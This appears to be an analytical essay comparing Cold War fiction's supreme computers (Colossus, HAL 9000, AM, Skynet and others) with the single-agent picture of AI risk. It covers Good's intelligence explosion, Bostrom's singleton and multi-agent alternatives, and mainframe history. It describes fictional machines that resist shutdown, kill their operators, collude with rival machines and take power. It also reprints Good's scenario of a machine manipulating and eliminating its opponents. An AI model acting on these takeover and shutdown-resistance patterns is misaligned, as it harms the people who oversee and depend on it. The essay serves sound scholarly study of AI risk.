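# Supreme Computers in Cold War Fiction and the Single-Agent Picture of AI Risk

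## Supreme computers in fiction and the single agent in AI risk writing

A supreme computer is a fictional machine, usually a single installation, that governs or destroys a whole society or crew. Novelists and film-makers invented many of them between the 1950s and the 1980s. Writing on AI risk, which treats artificial intelligence as a possible danger to all of humanity, mostly came later. Much of it describes a similar danger, in which one machine grows more capable than its makers and takes power, and nobody can stop it. The similarity has several possible explanations, with quite different implications for how seriously to take this picture of AI risk.

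### Four machines

Colossus, in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film of it, is a computer in charge of the American defence network that joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and the two end up ruling as one. (*Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) dates the film to 1970, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* dates it to 1969.) HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, kills all but one of the crew. AM, in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), is a merger of the American, Russian and Chinese war computers that exterminates humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Skynet, in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), is a computer defence network that becomes self-aware and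 starts a nuclear war to annihilate the human race.

Skynet is probably the best known of these fictional computers today. Pop-culture fans have long used its name as a synonym for AI, according to Reason's 2024 review of *The Terminator*.

HAL differs from the other three, which began as military systems. It rules a spaceship rather than a planet, and its killings follow something like a nervous breakdown, whereas The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the film's Colossus "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent". All four are hostile or become so, but they are only some of the computers in fiction. In the same year as Jones's novel, Robert A. Heinlein published *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which the central computer of a lunar colony helps the colonists win their freedom. Isaac Asimov consistently favoured the idea of a society run by machines, according to the encyclopedia's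 entry *Computers*.

### The single-agent picture

In the single-agent picture of AI risk, one AI system with goals of its own outgrows all its rivals and all human control. The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) wrote in *TASRA* that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks had so far focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system, meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers or users want. This was an informed judgement, not a count of papers. Russell had used the framing himself in a 2019 model of the human race and its machines, "each construed monolithically".

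The picture has five parts, and a writer can accept some of them without the others.

1. One system. The danger comes from one AI with one set of aims, rather than from a market or a crowd of programs. The system may run on thousands of computers; so long as the copies all work towards the same end, they count as one agent.
2. Goals of its own. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions so as to bring about some outcome. Its goals are "its own" when that outcome differs from the one its makers wanted. Hatred and consciousness are optional. Critch and Russell trace this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the difficulty of making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people really prefer.
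3. Rapid self-improvement. The system gets better at the work of making AI systems better, and so pulls away from everyone else.
4. Resistance to switching off. People who notice the danger find that they cannot pull the plug. The British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1970 how this might go, in a passage that lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could put robots in their place. Next it could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.
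5. Decisive power. The system's lead becomes so large that no government, company or other AI can check it.

The single-agent picture is usually contrasted with a multi-agent account, in which harm comes from many interacting systems and no single system takes over. Critch and Russell give an example they call the "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, because firms that keep humans in charge are slower and more expensive than their automated competitors. The automated firms come to trade mainly with one another. Each pursues a blend of profit, size and market share, and together they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until human survival is in doubt. By then people depend on these firms too heavily to shut them down easily. The story includes loss of control and a kind of resistance to shutdown, but no single agent. Critch and Russell's real-world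 example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions among different companies' trading algorithms wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Humans were able to step in and reverse the damage.

### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singleton

Three technical terms carry most of the theory. They are easy to run together, because the best-known scenario uses all of them at once.

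*Superintelligence* means a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that only plays chess or only does mathematics does not qualify. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it runs on. It might run on one digital computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue, so the word does not imply a single great machine.

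Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, distinguished two kinds of superintelligence in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years' worth of dog thoughts. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

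The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any human could, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) describes the version that later writers most often have in mind. A "seed AI", an AI able to modify itself, makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and each cycle is faster than the last. Bostrom wrote that this could take weeks or hours.

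How fast such a process runs depends on how steeply the cycles shorten. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the redesigns together never take more than two years, however many there are. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, each cycle is still faster than the last, but the total grows without limit, and ten thousand redesigns take nearly ten years. The size of the gains matters too, since a long run of quick but ever smaller improvements may not add up to much. "Each cycle is faster" is therefore a weaker claim than "weeks, hours", which needs an extra premise about the rate.

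A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom coined the term. Under the definition in his 2005 note *What is a Singleton?*, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as well as a friendly superintelligent machine, and he allowed that a universal, self-enforcing moral code might also qualify. A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and it can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom saw a benefit in having one agency at the top, because it could end arms races and other failures of coordination. The risk is that when a singleton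 goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no healthy society is left to invade, take in refugees or set an example. AI is one of several routes to a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

A world republic would be a singleton even if no superintelligence existed. If a dozen superintelligences were rivals, there would be no singleton. An intelligence explosion might produce either outcome, and Bostrom's 2009 essay allows for a transition that is "abrupt and singular" as well as one that is gradual and "multi-polar". Colossus comes close to being a singleton at the end of the film, while HAL controls only one ship and is far from being one.

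Vinge used *Singularity* to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the old models of human affairs stop working, not a single agent. He listed four ways this might happen: superhuman computers might "wake up", large networks and their users might "wake up" together, people might merge with their machines through close interfaces, or biologists might improve the human brain. Reason presents Skynet as the embodiment of the Singularity, but Skynet fits only the first of these.

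### Why the stories and the theory look alike

Four answers are in play.

One view is that Cold War fiction led writers on AI risk to imagine a single hostile machine, because they or their readers knew the novels and films. If so, the writers should have left evidence, such as borrowed scenes and vocabulary or recollections of what they had read. The theory of AI risk should also have looked different without Colossus and HAL.

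The common-cause view is that novelists and theorists drew separately on large central computers and the Cold War institutions that bought them, without needing to borrow from each other. If so, ideas in both the novels and the journals may not suit later hardware, because they came from the computers of the 1960s.

Others hold that the single-agent picture has an argument independent of the fiction. Someone who had never heard of a supreme computer could start with Good's point about machines that design machines, add claims about goals and competitive leads, and conclude that one system would become dominant. On this view, the picture should be judged by whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, with little weight given to its history.

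The remaining possibility is that the likeness is real and that Jones and Cameron, in thinking about what a powerful machine with control of weapons might do, got the outline right. This is a stronger claim than the previous answer because it requires defending at least the main lines of the plots, whereas a defender of the argument can regard the films as misleading in nearly every detail.

Some of these answers are compatible. Borrowing and common cause are rival accounts of where the picture came from, though each may explain part of it. Whether there is a sound argument for the picture is a separate question, because a person can first meet an idea in a film and later find good reasons for it.

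### Resemblance, influence and doubt

People arguing about the films and the theory often conflate three claims that each need their own support: that the two resemble each other, that one influenced the other, and that an idea with such a source deserves less trust.

How closely the fictional computers resemble the single agent depends on the level of detail and the choice of stories. The description "a machine takes power" fits both Colossus and the single-agent picture, but Skynet no longer matches that picture once the description includes a time-travelling assassin. Choosing four hostile machines also makes the resemblance look stronger, since Heinlein's helpful lunar computer would have fit poorly.

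If the stories influenced the theory, the theory would have been different without them. Order in time and a strong likeness do not establish this. The timeline compiled by lukeprog puts Jones's *Colossus* in the same sequence as Good's papers, under a heading about convergence toward a singleton. Next to it is a passage, also from 1966, by a writer named Cade, who argued that nations would hand their major decisions to intelligent machines or submit to nations that had, until one "single supreme central authority" ruled the Earth. The dates cannot show whether Jones and Cade had a common source, whether one knew of the other's idea, or neither. One reason lukeprog gave for compiling such histories was that they help in judging how often people reach these conclusions independently. Scientists can also influence novelists, in which case a likeness between story and theory does not count against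 the theory.

Doubting a belief because of its source is the hardest step to justify. Someone who first hears about asteroid impacts from a disaster film has reason to distrust her sense of how often they happen and how easily a small crew could deflect an asteroid, but no reason to conclude that asteroids never hit the Earth. An unreliable source is a reason to doubt a belief to the extent that the belief depends on that source.

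Suppose many clever people expect a single AI to take power, and someone treats their agreement as evidence that it will. The strength of that evidence is the probability of the agreement if the forecast is true, divided by its probability if the forecast is false. With invented figures of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio is 3, so the agreement triples the odds that the forecast is true. But if decades of films would have led the same people to the same expectation anyway, the second figure might be 0.8. The ratio would then be about 1.1, and their agreement would barely change the odds.

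That discount applies to agreement and to the feeling that a scenario is plausible, but not to an explicit argument such as Good's, which anyone can check step by step without asking where he got the idea. Fiction could still do harm by influencing what researchers study. If stories about one great machine led them to work mainly on one great machine, the production web might go unstudied even if the researchers' arguments were sound.

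## How the machines in the stories take control

Colossus, HAL, AM and Skynet can each supply a picture of AI risk, but their plots work quite differently. They differ in the practical details that matter: who built the machine, what they connected it to, how it got power over people, what it wanted, and why nobody switched it off. Jones's novel *Colossus* and Sargent's film of it need separate accounts because Sargent changed several of these details.

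### Colossus in the novel

Charles Forbin, a scientist, builds Colossus for the United States of North America. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes it as a computer that reacts automatically to nuclear aggression. The president is eager to activate it, but Forbin has misgivings. When a colleague suggests that scientists should not be allowed to read *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else.

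Jones puts Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles. The government expects an unemotional computer that nobody can interfere with to make the world safer, so it makes that control irreversible and deliberately leaves out an off switch. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the line that once the machine starts, "no human being can touch Colossus".

Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. According to Hachette's summary, Forbin's computer should not be able to ask for anything, and it is already processing data more than 100 times faster than his team expected. Both governments allow the link. The two machines start with mathematics and go on to exchange scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too quickly for either side to follow. Fearing for their military secrets, the leaders cut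 the connection. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and each refuses to shoot down the missile heading for its own country until the link is restored. The leaders give in and the machines destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

This threat works because there are two machines. Colossus is supposed to defend America from Soviet missiles, and Guardian the Soviet Union from American ones. When both stop defending at the same moment, each government faces an attack with no defence, and neither can end the danger by dealing with its own computer alone.

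Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, Kupri, try to regain control gradually by disabling the warheads during routine maintenance. The computers order Kupri's death and watch Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones. Forbin tells Colossus, which does not understand sex, that humans need it regularly. He is then allowed private visits from a colleague, Cleo Markham, who carries messages to the saboteurs. Colossus still notices that someone has tampered with a warhead. It detonates the warhead in its silo and punishes the Americans by destroying Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. It also orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight and evicts the inhabitants. At the end Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to respect and love it. He answers "Never!", and Jones ends the book with "Never?"

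In the two sequels, which Dellinger also summarises, people do manage to disable Colossus. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) opens five years later, when a religious movement called the Sect worships the machine. Forbin and his allies strip it of its memory using instructions radioed from Mars, then learn that Colossus had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians, who are now on their way. The Martians demand half the world's oxygen. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) Forbin's colleague Blake and his group get the computer working again, and the dictator of the first book and the film ends the trilogy as the guardian of humanity until people learn enough to guard themselves.

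### Colossus in the film

Sargent's 1970 film keeps the two computers, the link and the exchange of missiles. It adds a nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat for Colossus, Forbin's machine. Colossus first announces that there is another system, which the CIA had failed to identify. When the leaders cut the link, Colossus fires a missile at an oil field in Siberia and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile in time, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town.

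The merger is more explicit in the film, where Colossus acquires a voice and announces that it has fused with Guardian. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an entry on the fictional-technology website Sci-fi interfaces, follows the machine as its name changes from Colossus to Unity to World Control. When programmers try to overload it with a doctored test program, it has them shot. It then explodes two missiles in their silos, killing thousands, and plans a larger computer complex on Crete, which will displace the island's 500,000 inhabitants. Forbin's last word is again "Never!", this time without the question mark.

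Critics disagree about what this Colossus wants. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it develops "ambitions of its own" and ignores its orders. In Sci-fi interfaces' *Report Card* (2019), the machine does what people asked it to do, but has to constrain them severely to achieve it. The reviewer prefers the film to the *Terminator* series because the audience learns why the computer becomes murderous. The machine's closing broadcast supports the second reading, because Colossus claims to have prevented war, as its makers intended. But it also promises to raise humanity to new heights under its absolute rule, which nobody asked for.

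### HAL 9000

In *2001*, HAL controls every system on a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL knows the real purpose of the voyage, which mission control has hidden from Bowman and Poole. Mission control has an identical 9000 computer.

HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts bring the part inside, test it and find nothing wrong. Mission control then reports that the twin computer disagrees with HAL, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small repair craft, a pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect its higher functions if the computer proves wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. It uses a pod to kill Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off life support to the three sleepers, and refuses to let Bowman back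 in when he returns from retrieving Poole's body. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock without a helmet, climbs into the computer's memory room and removes its modules one by one.

HAL is the only one of the four computers that someone switches off in the original story. It nearly prevents this because it controls the doors and the air and learns of the plan in advance. In *The Closed World*, a study of Cold War computing, the historian Paul Edwards groups HAL with the film version of Colossus as "disembodied, panoptic AIs", machines that have no body to fight and see everything around them.

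HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. Franklin attributes the killings to a psychosis caused by a conflict between HAL's logical nature and "a programmed lie". Clarke gives this explanation in the novel he wrote alongside the film and Kubrick leaves the audience to infer it, but HAL does not want to rule anyone in either version.

### AM

In Ellison's story, one prisoner briefly tells another how AM began. The Cold War turns into a third world war, which becomes too complicated for people to run. The Americans, the Russians and the Chinese each build an underground computer to manage it, and keep adding machinery until it runs through the whole planet. One day AM becomes conscious, links its parts together and feeds itself data for killing until only five people are left. The letters first stand for Allied Mastercomputer, then Adaptive Manipulator and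 later Aggressive Menace, before AM takes the name as a statement that it exists.

AM wants revenge on its makers, whom it hates for giving it a mind but no way to move about or create anything. Nobody can switch it off because everyone who might have done so is dead. The story takes place inside the machine, 109 years after the killing. At the end, the narrator, Ted, and a woman named Ellen kill the other three captives to spare them further torture, and Ted then kills Ellen too. AM changes his body so that he cannot kill himself and has no mouth to scream with.

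### Skynet

Kyle Reese, a soldier sent from 2029, explains Skynet to Sarah Connor in a few lines while they hide in a car. Cyberdyne Systems built it for the American military as a network of defence computers, connected to everything and with the authority to run it all. It became intelligent in some new way, came to regard all people as a threat rather than only the enemy, and decided on extermination in a microsecond. Cameron gives no further explanation of how it became intelligent.

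In the first film, Skynet acts too quickly for anyone to try to switch it off, and people then fight the machines for decades. Led by Sarah's son, they have already smashed Skynet's defences when it sends a killer robot back to 1984 to murder her before she can have him. She crushes the robot in a hydraulic press, but the nuclear war is still to come. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the operators panic and try to shut Skynet down. It responds by firing missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

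| Story | Who built it | What it was connected to | How it gained power | What it wanted | Why it could not be switched off | How it ends | How many machines at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus*, novel (1966) | Forbin's team, for the United States of North America | The country's nuclear missiles | Joined Guardian and threatened cities | Peace under its own rule | Impregnable by design; punished sabotage with missiles | Colossus rules; Forbin's refusal is in doubt | Two |
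| *Colossus*, film (1970) | Forbin's team, for the United States | American and allied nuclear missiles | Fused with Guardian and threatened cities | Peace under its own rule | Own reactor and radioactive moat; killed the programmers who tried | World Control rules; Forbin refuses to accept it | Two |
| *2001* (1968) | A plant in Urbana, Illinois | All the ship's systems | Crew depended on it for air, doors and pods | To carry out the mission and avoid disconnection | It could, once Bowman got past the doors | Bowman disconnects HAL and goes on alone | Two: HAL and a twin on Earth |
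| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | The American, Russian and Chinese sides in a world war | The machinery of that war | Linked up and killed almost everyone | Revenge on its makers | Nobody was left to do it | Ted lives on, unable to speak or die | Three |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Cyberdyne Systems, for the American military | The whole defence network | Started a nuclear war | To remove a threat | It acted in a microsecond | The robot dies in 1984; the war is still to come | One |

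### Power that people hand over

In each of these stories, people give the machine most of its power before anything goes wrong. Colossus and Skynet command the weapons, the computers that become AM run a world war, and HAL operates the airlocks. None of them has to get rich, recruit followers or escape from a laboratory.

Superior intelligence plays a smaller part in the takeovers than one might expect. Sci-fi interfaces complains that the characters in the *Colossus* film mostly talk about the machine's brilliance. In one scene, Markham tells Forbin that Colossus switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, which the reviewer notes is basic "if-then" automation. Its exchange of theories with Guardian is more impressive, but the governments obey because it controls the missiles. If a much less intelligent computer had thought to make the same demand, it could have done so with the same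 missiles and armour.

In Good's intelligence explosion, redesign comes first, and any power over people would follow from it. Colossus takes over the world before it orders the computer on the Isle of Wight, so it improves itself using power it already has. AM and Skynet become conscious without any series of redesigns.

The difference affects what the stories can teach. The obvious lesson of *Colossus* is to keep computers away from the missiles, or at least to keep an off switch. This would work in Jones's world and would probably have prevented Skynet too, but it would do much less against a system that started with no weapons and acquired them by outsmarting everyone else. A critical essay on the film, *Colossus*, calls the film's critique "so obvious and implausible" that it has little force. This objection is strongest against the handover, in which a government gives away its entire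 arsenal with no means of getting it back, a step that Good's argument does not require.

### One machine, or several that become one

Only *The Terminator* begins with one supreme machine. HAL has an equal on Earth, and Jones and Ellison start with rival machines, from which a single ruler later emerges.

The number of computers at the start of *Colossus* and Ellison's story follows the politics of the period. Jones has two superpowers with one computer each, and Ellison has three. Every government that could afford a war computer built one, so an author who wanted a single world ruler had to reduce them to one. In both stories the computers merge, and none defeats the others. Guardian joins with Colossus, and the American and Russian computers become parts of AM.

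Jones's novel is a poor match for the single-agent picture, in which one system outgrows its rivals. Colossus and Guardian are more like two competitors that collude. Each government relies on its computer to oppose the other side's, and the plan fails because the two computers have more in common with each other than with the people they are meant to protect. The novel could illustrate the risks of a world with many AI systems just as well as the risks of a single one.

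In *2001*, by contrast, a second machine serves as an independent check on the first. HAL's twin computer on Earth provides the evidence that HAL has made a mistake. The check works for a while, leading Bowman and Poole to consider disconnecting HAL, but HAL then attacks them. If HAL had been the only computer of its kind, they would have had less reason to doubt it.

The stories might still have spread the image of a single ruler, even though two of them explain how several computers became one. Ellison covers the merger in a few lines, and AM is a single voice on every page that follows. By the end of the film, Colossus speaks for Guardian as well, so a viewer who remembers only the last half hour remembers one machine. Finding out whether the stories did spread this image would require looking at what readers and viewers took from them, not just at the plots.

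### Other computers in the stock

Different stories would have given a different pattern. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four machines, one for each region of the world, manage the economy together. They notice that a political movement wants to get rid of them, and they arrange small economic setbacks that remove its members from their positions. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so they have to protect themselves for its sake. They never threaten anyone, and hardly anybody realises that people no longer run the world, though the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works it out and is pleased.

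Multivac, a giant computer that appears in many of Asimov's stories, usually serves people, though its influence can be enormous. In "Franchise" (1955) it decides a national election by questioning one voter. In 1975 Asimov wrote a story for the *New York Times* about a rebellion against it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the story as a satire that raises the question of whether such a rebellion would be desirable or even necessary.

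Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is closer to a tragedy. Small black robots, all directed by one central computer on a distant planet, arrive in town under orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. Because nearly everything that people enjoy could hurt them, the robots gradually forbid driving, carpentry and much else, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, who built them to end war, tries to destroy the central computer with a long-range weapon and fails. The computer is carrying out a kind-sounding instruction without limit, not acting from hatred, a wish for power or a malfunction, so it comes closer than AM or Skynet to the worry about goals in the single-agent picture. The story predates *Colossus* by nearly twenty years.

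WOPR, the war-gaming computer in *WarGames* (1983), nearly ends the world, though that is not its goal. Officials put it in charge of the missiles after many launch officers refuse to turn their keys in an exercise. A teenager dials into it, thinking he has reached a games company, and starts a game of thermonuclear war. WOPR keeps playing and begins to search for the real launch codes. The military cannot shut it down, because the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed the headquarters, and would launch the missiles. WOPR stops after it plays itself at noughts and crosses, then at nuclear war, and concludes that nobody can win.

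Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) departs furthest from the image of a great computer in a mountain. P-1 is a program that Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes to break into other computers. It travels along the telephone links between IBM machines, takes some of their storage for itself and hides from their operators. Burgess believes he has lost it, but three years later it contacts him, and by then it can think and hold a conversation. Nobody hands P-1 power, unlike the machines in the four better-known plots. It also cannot be shut down from one place, since it runs on a great many computers that belong to other people. Yet it is one agent, because all its parts work towards the same end. Of all these fictional machines, it most resembles the software that later writers on AI risk had in mind. Arthur C. Clarke had already imagined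 the world's telephone network coming to life in "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964).

### What Marcia Ascher found in 1962

These stories were picked because a powerful computer is at the centre of them. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) gives a better idea of what was typical. Marcia Ascher, an assistant professor of mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed the themes of science fiction about computers for *Computers and Automation*, a magazine for people who worked with computers. Her bibliography lists 28 works of fiction. Three are older than the electronic computer: Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", in which a chess-playing machine strangles its inventor, and Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which an artificial brain builds an army of enormous robots. The other 25 date from 1947 to 1962.

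Ascher began with machines dominating people. All the takeovers and murders she described under this heading come from those three early works. The only recent story in that section is "Problem for Emmy" (1952), in which a computer repeatedly types the question "Who am I?" and harms nobody. She concluded that domination "no longer seems to be a major theme".

Some of the stories, though again not most, share a related theme, the destruction of humanity through the misuse of technology. In two of them, the computer doesn't attack anyone. In "The Predicting Machine" (1959), the United Nations asks a computer what the world will be like in 2200 and learns that humans will be extinct. In Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God", a computer prints out every name of God for a monastery, after which the stars go out.

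What Ascher found far more often was an insistence that people remain responsible for what computers do. She divided this into several themes.

- Creativity. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958) people have forgotten how to do arithmetic, and one man rediscovers it with pencil and paper. In Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Eggheads* (1961) rebellious authors smash the machines that write all the novels and find that they cannot write any themselves.
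- Good or evil use. The designer of a computer in Clarke's "The Pacifist" adds a circuit that makes it answer military problems with insults. Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953) has a computer that keeps a totalitarian government in power, until its chief programmer starts a revolution by blaming crimes on a man who does not exist.
- Literal instructions. Computers do exactly what people tell them, and people leave things out. In one story the omission of a small detail from a program throws a whole railway into confusion. In Walter Miller's "Dumb Waiter" (1952) a computer that runs most of a city's routine tasks interferes with the return of its population, three years after a wartime evacuation.

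She also noticed that most stories with a central computer extended a use that already existed or that somebody was considering, such as election forecasting, advertising, student registration or chess. Writers extrapolated from the computers around them, which did office work and calculations, so their fictional machines mostly did the same work on a larger scale.

Ascher offered a partial explanation for the lack of rebellions. Computers in fiction usually could not move, so the natural successors of the old murderous machines would be robots, which she had left out. But she doubted that robots were rebelling either. She quoted the anthologist Groff Conklin, who thought Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, had greatly strengthened the idea of the robot as an obedient servant.

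### How far the survey can be trusted

Ascher admitted that her examination was "not all inclusive", and her sample seems to underrepresent machines that rule. Six of the 28 works had appeared in *Computers and Automation*, whose readers presumably liked computers. Only two are novels, *Erewhon* and *The Silver Eggheads*. The list omits "The Evitable Conflict", "With Folded Hands" and several novels with a powerful central computer: Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951), Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) and Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960).

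The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction even says that revolutions against a machine that rules society have "long been commonplace" in the genre, and gives the books by Rayer and Dick as examples. This conflicts with Ascher less than it seems to, because a plot can be familiar to every regular reader and still account for a small share of what magazines print in a given year. There is evidence of that familiarity as early as 1946, in Murray Leinster's comic story "A Logic Named Joe", which Franklin discusses. The narrator assures his readers that Joe is not like "one of these ambitious robots you read about", a joke that only works if readers had already met plenty of them.

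A second list, Aberystwyth University's chronology of computers in fiction, is consistent with Ascher's. It gives seven novels and stories for 1960 to 1964. Three concern literature written by machines, one an indexing system that collapses, and one a robot psychiatrist. The other two are *Vulcan's Hammer*, which has a conscious computer, and Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible*, which has autonomous machines. Seven works are too few to prove much, but they do not suggest that Ascher missed many stories about tyrannical computers.

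Ascher's survey does not cover the later years, when Colossus, AM, HAL and Skynet appeared. Franklin writes that fiction about computers wiping out or mastering humanity "flourished in the 1960s", citing Jones in 1966 and Ellison in 1967. Martin Caidin's *The God Machine*, about a secret American computer that tries to take over the world by controlling people's minds, followed in 1968. So the theme that Ascher thought had faded came back within about five years. Even then it was not the only theme. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions several other books of 1966 with great computers in them, including one that governs the galaxy, one that becomes godlike and one that represents the next stage of evolution.

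### Was the supreme computer typical?

The supreme computer was probably not the most common type of fictional computer in the 1950s and early 1960s. The ordinary one was a tool that people misused, relied on too heavily or instructed badly. In the late 1960s the supreme computer was one prominent type among several. By the 1980s it appeared in the most famous films, but that does not mean it was the most common type.

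Ascher's survey counts against the claim that the theorists of the early 1960s absorbed the idea of a computer dictator because science fiction was full of it. The best-known examples could not have influenced Good's paper, which came out in 1965, before Jones, Ellison, Kubrick or Cameron had told their stories. Good could have read "With Folded Hands" or Hamilton, or picked up the general idea from older tales of machines in revolt, but an argument for influence would have to name such a story and show that he knew it. People who wrote about AI risk from the 1990s onwards, however, could easily have seen all three films.

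Ascher also reported that the public still feared machines taking over, a fear the writers had largely dropped. In August 1961 her local newspaper, the *Ithaca Journal*, reassured worried readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Most of the later plots include some obstacle to doing so. Jones's government deliberately makes its computer impossible to switch off, HAL locks an astronaut out of the ship, AM kills everyone who could reach it, WOPR makes disconnection more dangerous than leaving it running, and P-1 runs on thousands of computers in other people's buildings.

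Ascher's own worry was less dramatic and was about how decisions were made. People said that the computer only gathered information and that a human being still made the choice. Ascher thought that by then the choice was "merely a last obvious step", because the programmers had already settled which questions to ask and which facts to count. Four years later, Jones's president hands over the missiles in a single announcement, but the transfer Ascher described could happen without an announcement or a machine with ambitions.

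Of the 28 works, George R. Price's short allegory "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957) is the closest to the later theory of AI risk. An inventor builds a series of computers and gives them the desire to reach goals, the ability to judge their own success, and the ability to change goals and pursue them by indirect means. He realises that the next series will also need the goal of benevolence. By then the existing machines have invented hideous weapons and will soon get over the wall around their field. His son wants to destroy them quickly, but the inventor says there is no need because they will destroy themselves.

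## Mainframes, air defence and the idea of one central computer

In 1966, the year Jones published his novel about a defence computer inside the Rocky Mountains, the North American air-defence command (NORAD) was moving its own computers into tunnels under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The common-cause view starts from parallels like this one. On the strongest version of that view, writers had hardly any choice about how to imagine a much more powerful computer. Every powerful computer of the time was a large, expensive machine in a guarded room, and the most ambitious customers were governments preparing for nuclear war. Anyone imagining a more powerful one, in a paperback or a scientific journal, would therefore start with a machine of that kind, owned by such a government.

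### Why people shared one big computer

A mainframe is a large, expensive central computer shared by many users or a whole organisation. In the 1960s it filled a room with cabinets and needed its own cooling and operators. Most users handed over a stack of punched cards and came back later for the printout. In *Learning about the Future from 2001*, the software designer Stephen Wolfram remembers seeing Kubrick's film in 1968, when he was eight, and assuming that he would have to join something like NASA to use computers like the ones on the screen.

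The economics favoured sharing. Herbert Grosch, an American computing pioneer, gave the reason in a 1953 paper, which The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big machine could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Grosch proposed a general rule: to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, you must do it a hundred times as fast. The reference entry *Grosch's law* gives the usual form:

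performance = constant × price²

If a $1 million machine does one unit of work an hour, a $4 million machine does 4² = 16 units, because it costs four times as much. Four $1 million machines would do only four units between them, a quarter as much for the same money. Splitting a budget equally among ten machines would give a tenth of the work of one large machine. A manager who believed this would buy the largest computer the organisation could afford and make everyone use it.

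Grosch's law was roughly right at first. Knight fitted a curve to computers from 1953 to 1961 and, according to The Shape of Code, got an exponent close to Grosch's. But in 1979 *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* called single measures of this sort "so oversimplified as to be meaningless". In 1985 *Grosch's law re-revisited* reported that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, but not between a small class and a large one. In 1987 *Economies of scale in computing* found no economies of scale. If so, the exponent is 1, four small machines do as much as one big machine at four times the price, and the economic case for centralising disappears.

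Even while it held, Grosch's law could not explain why anyone would imagine one computer for a whole country rather than one per company. Taken literally, it implies one machine for the entire planet. In practice there were thousands of mainframes, because sending data over long distances was expensive and organisations wanted to keep their own records.

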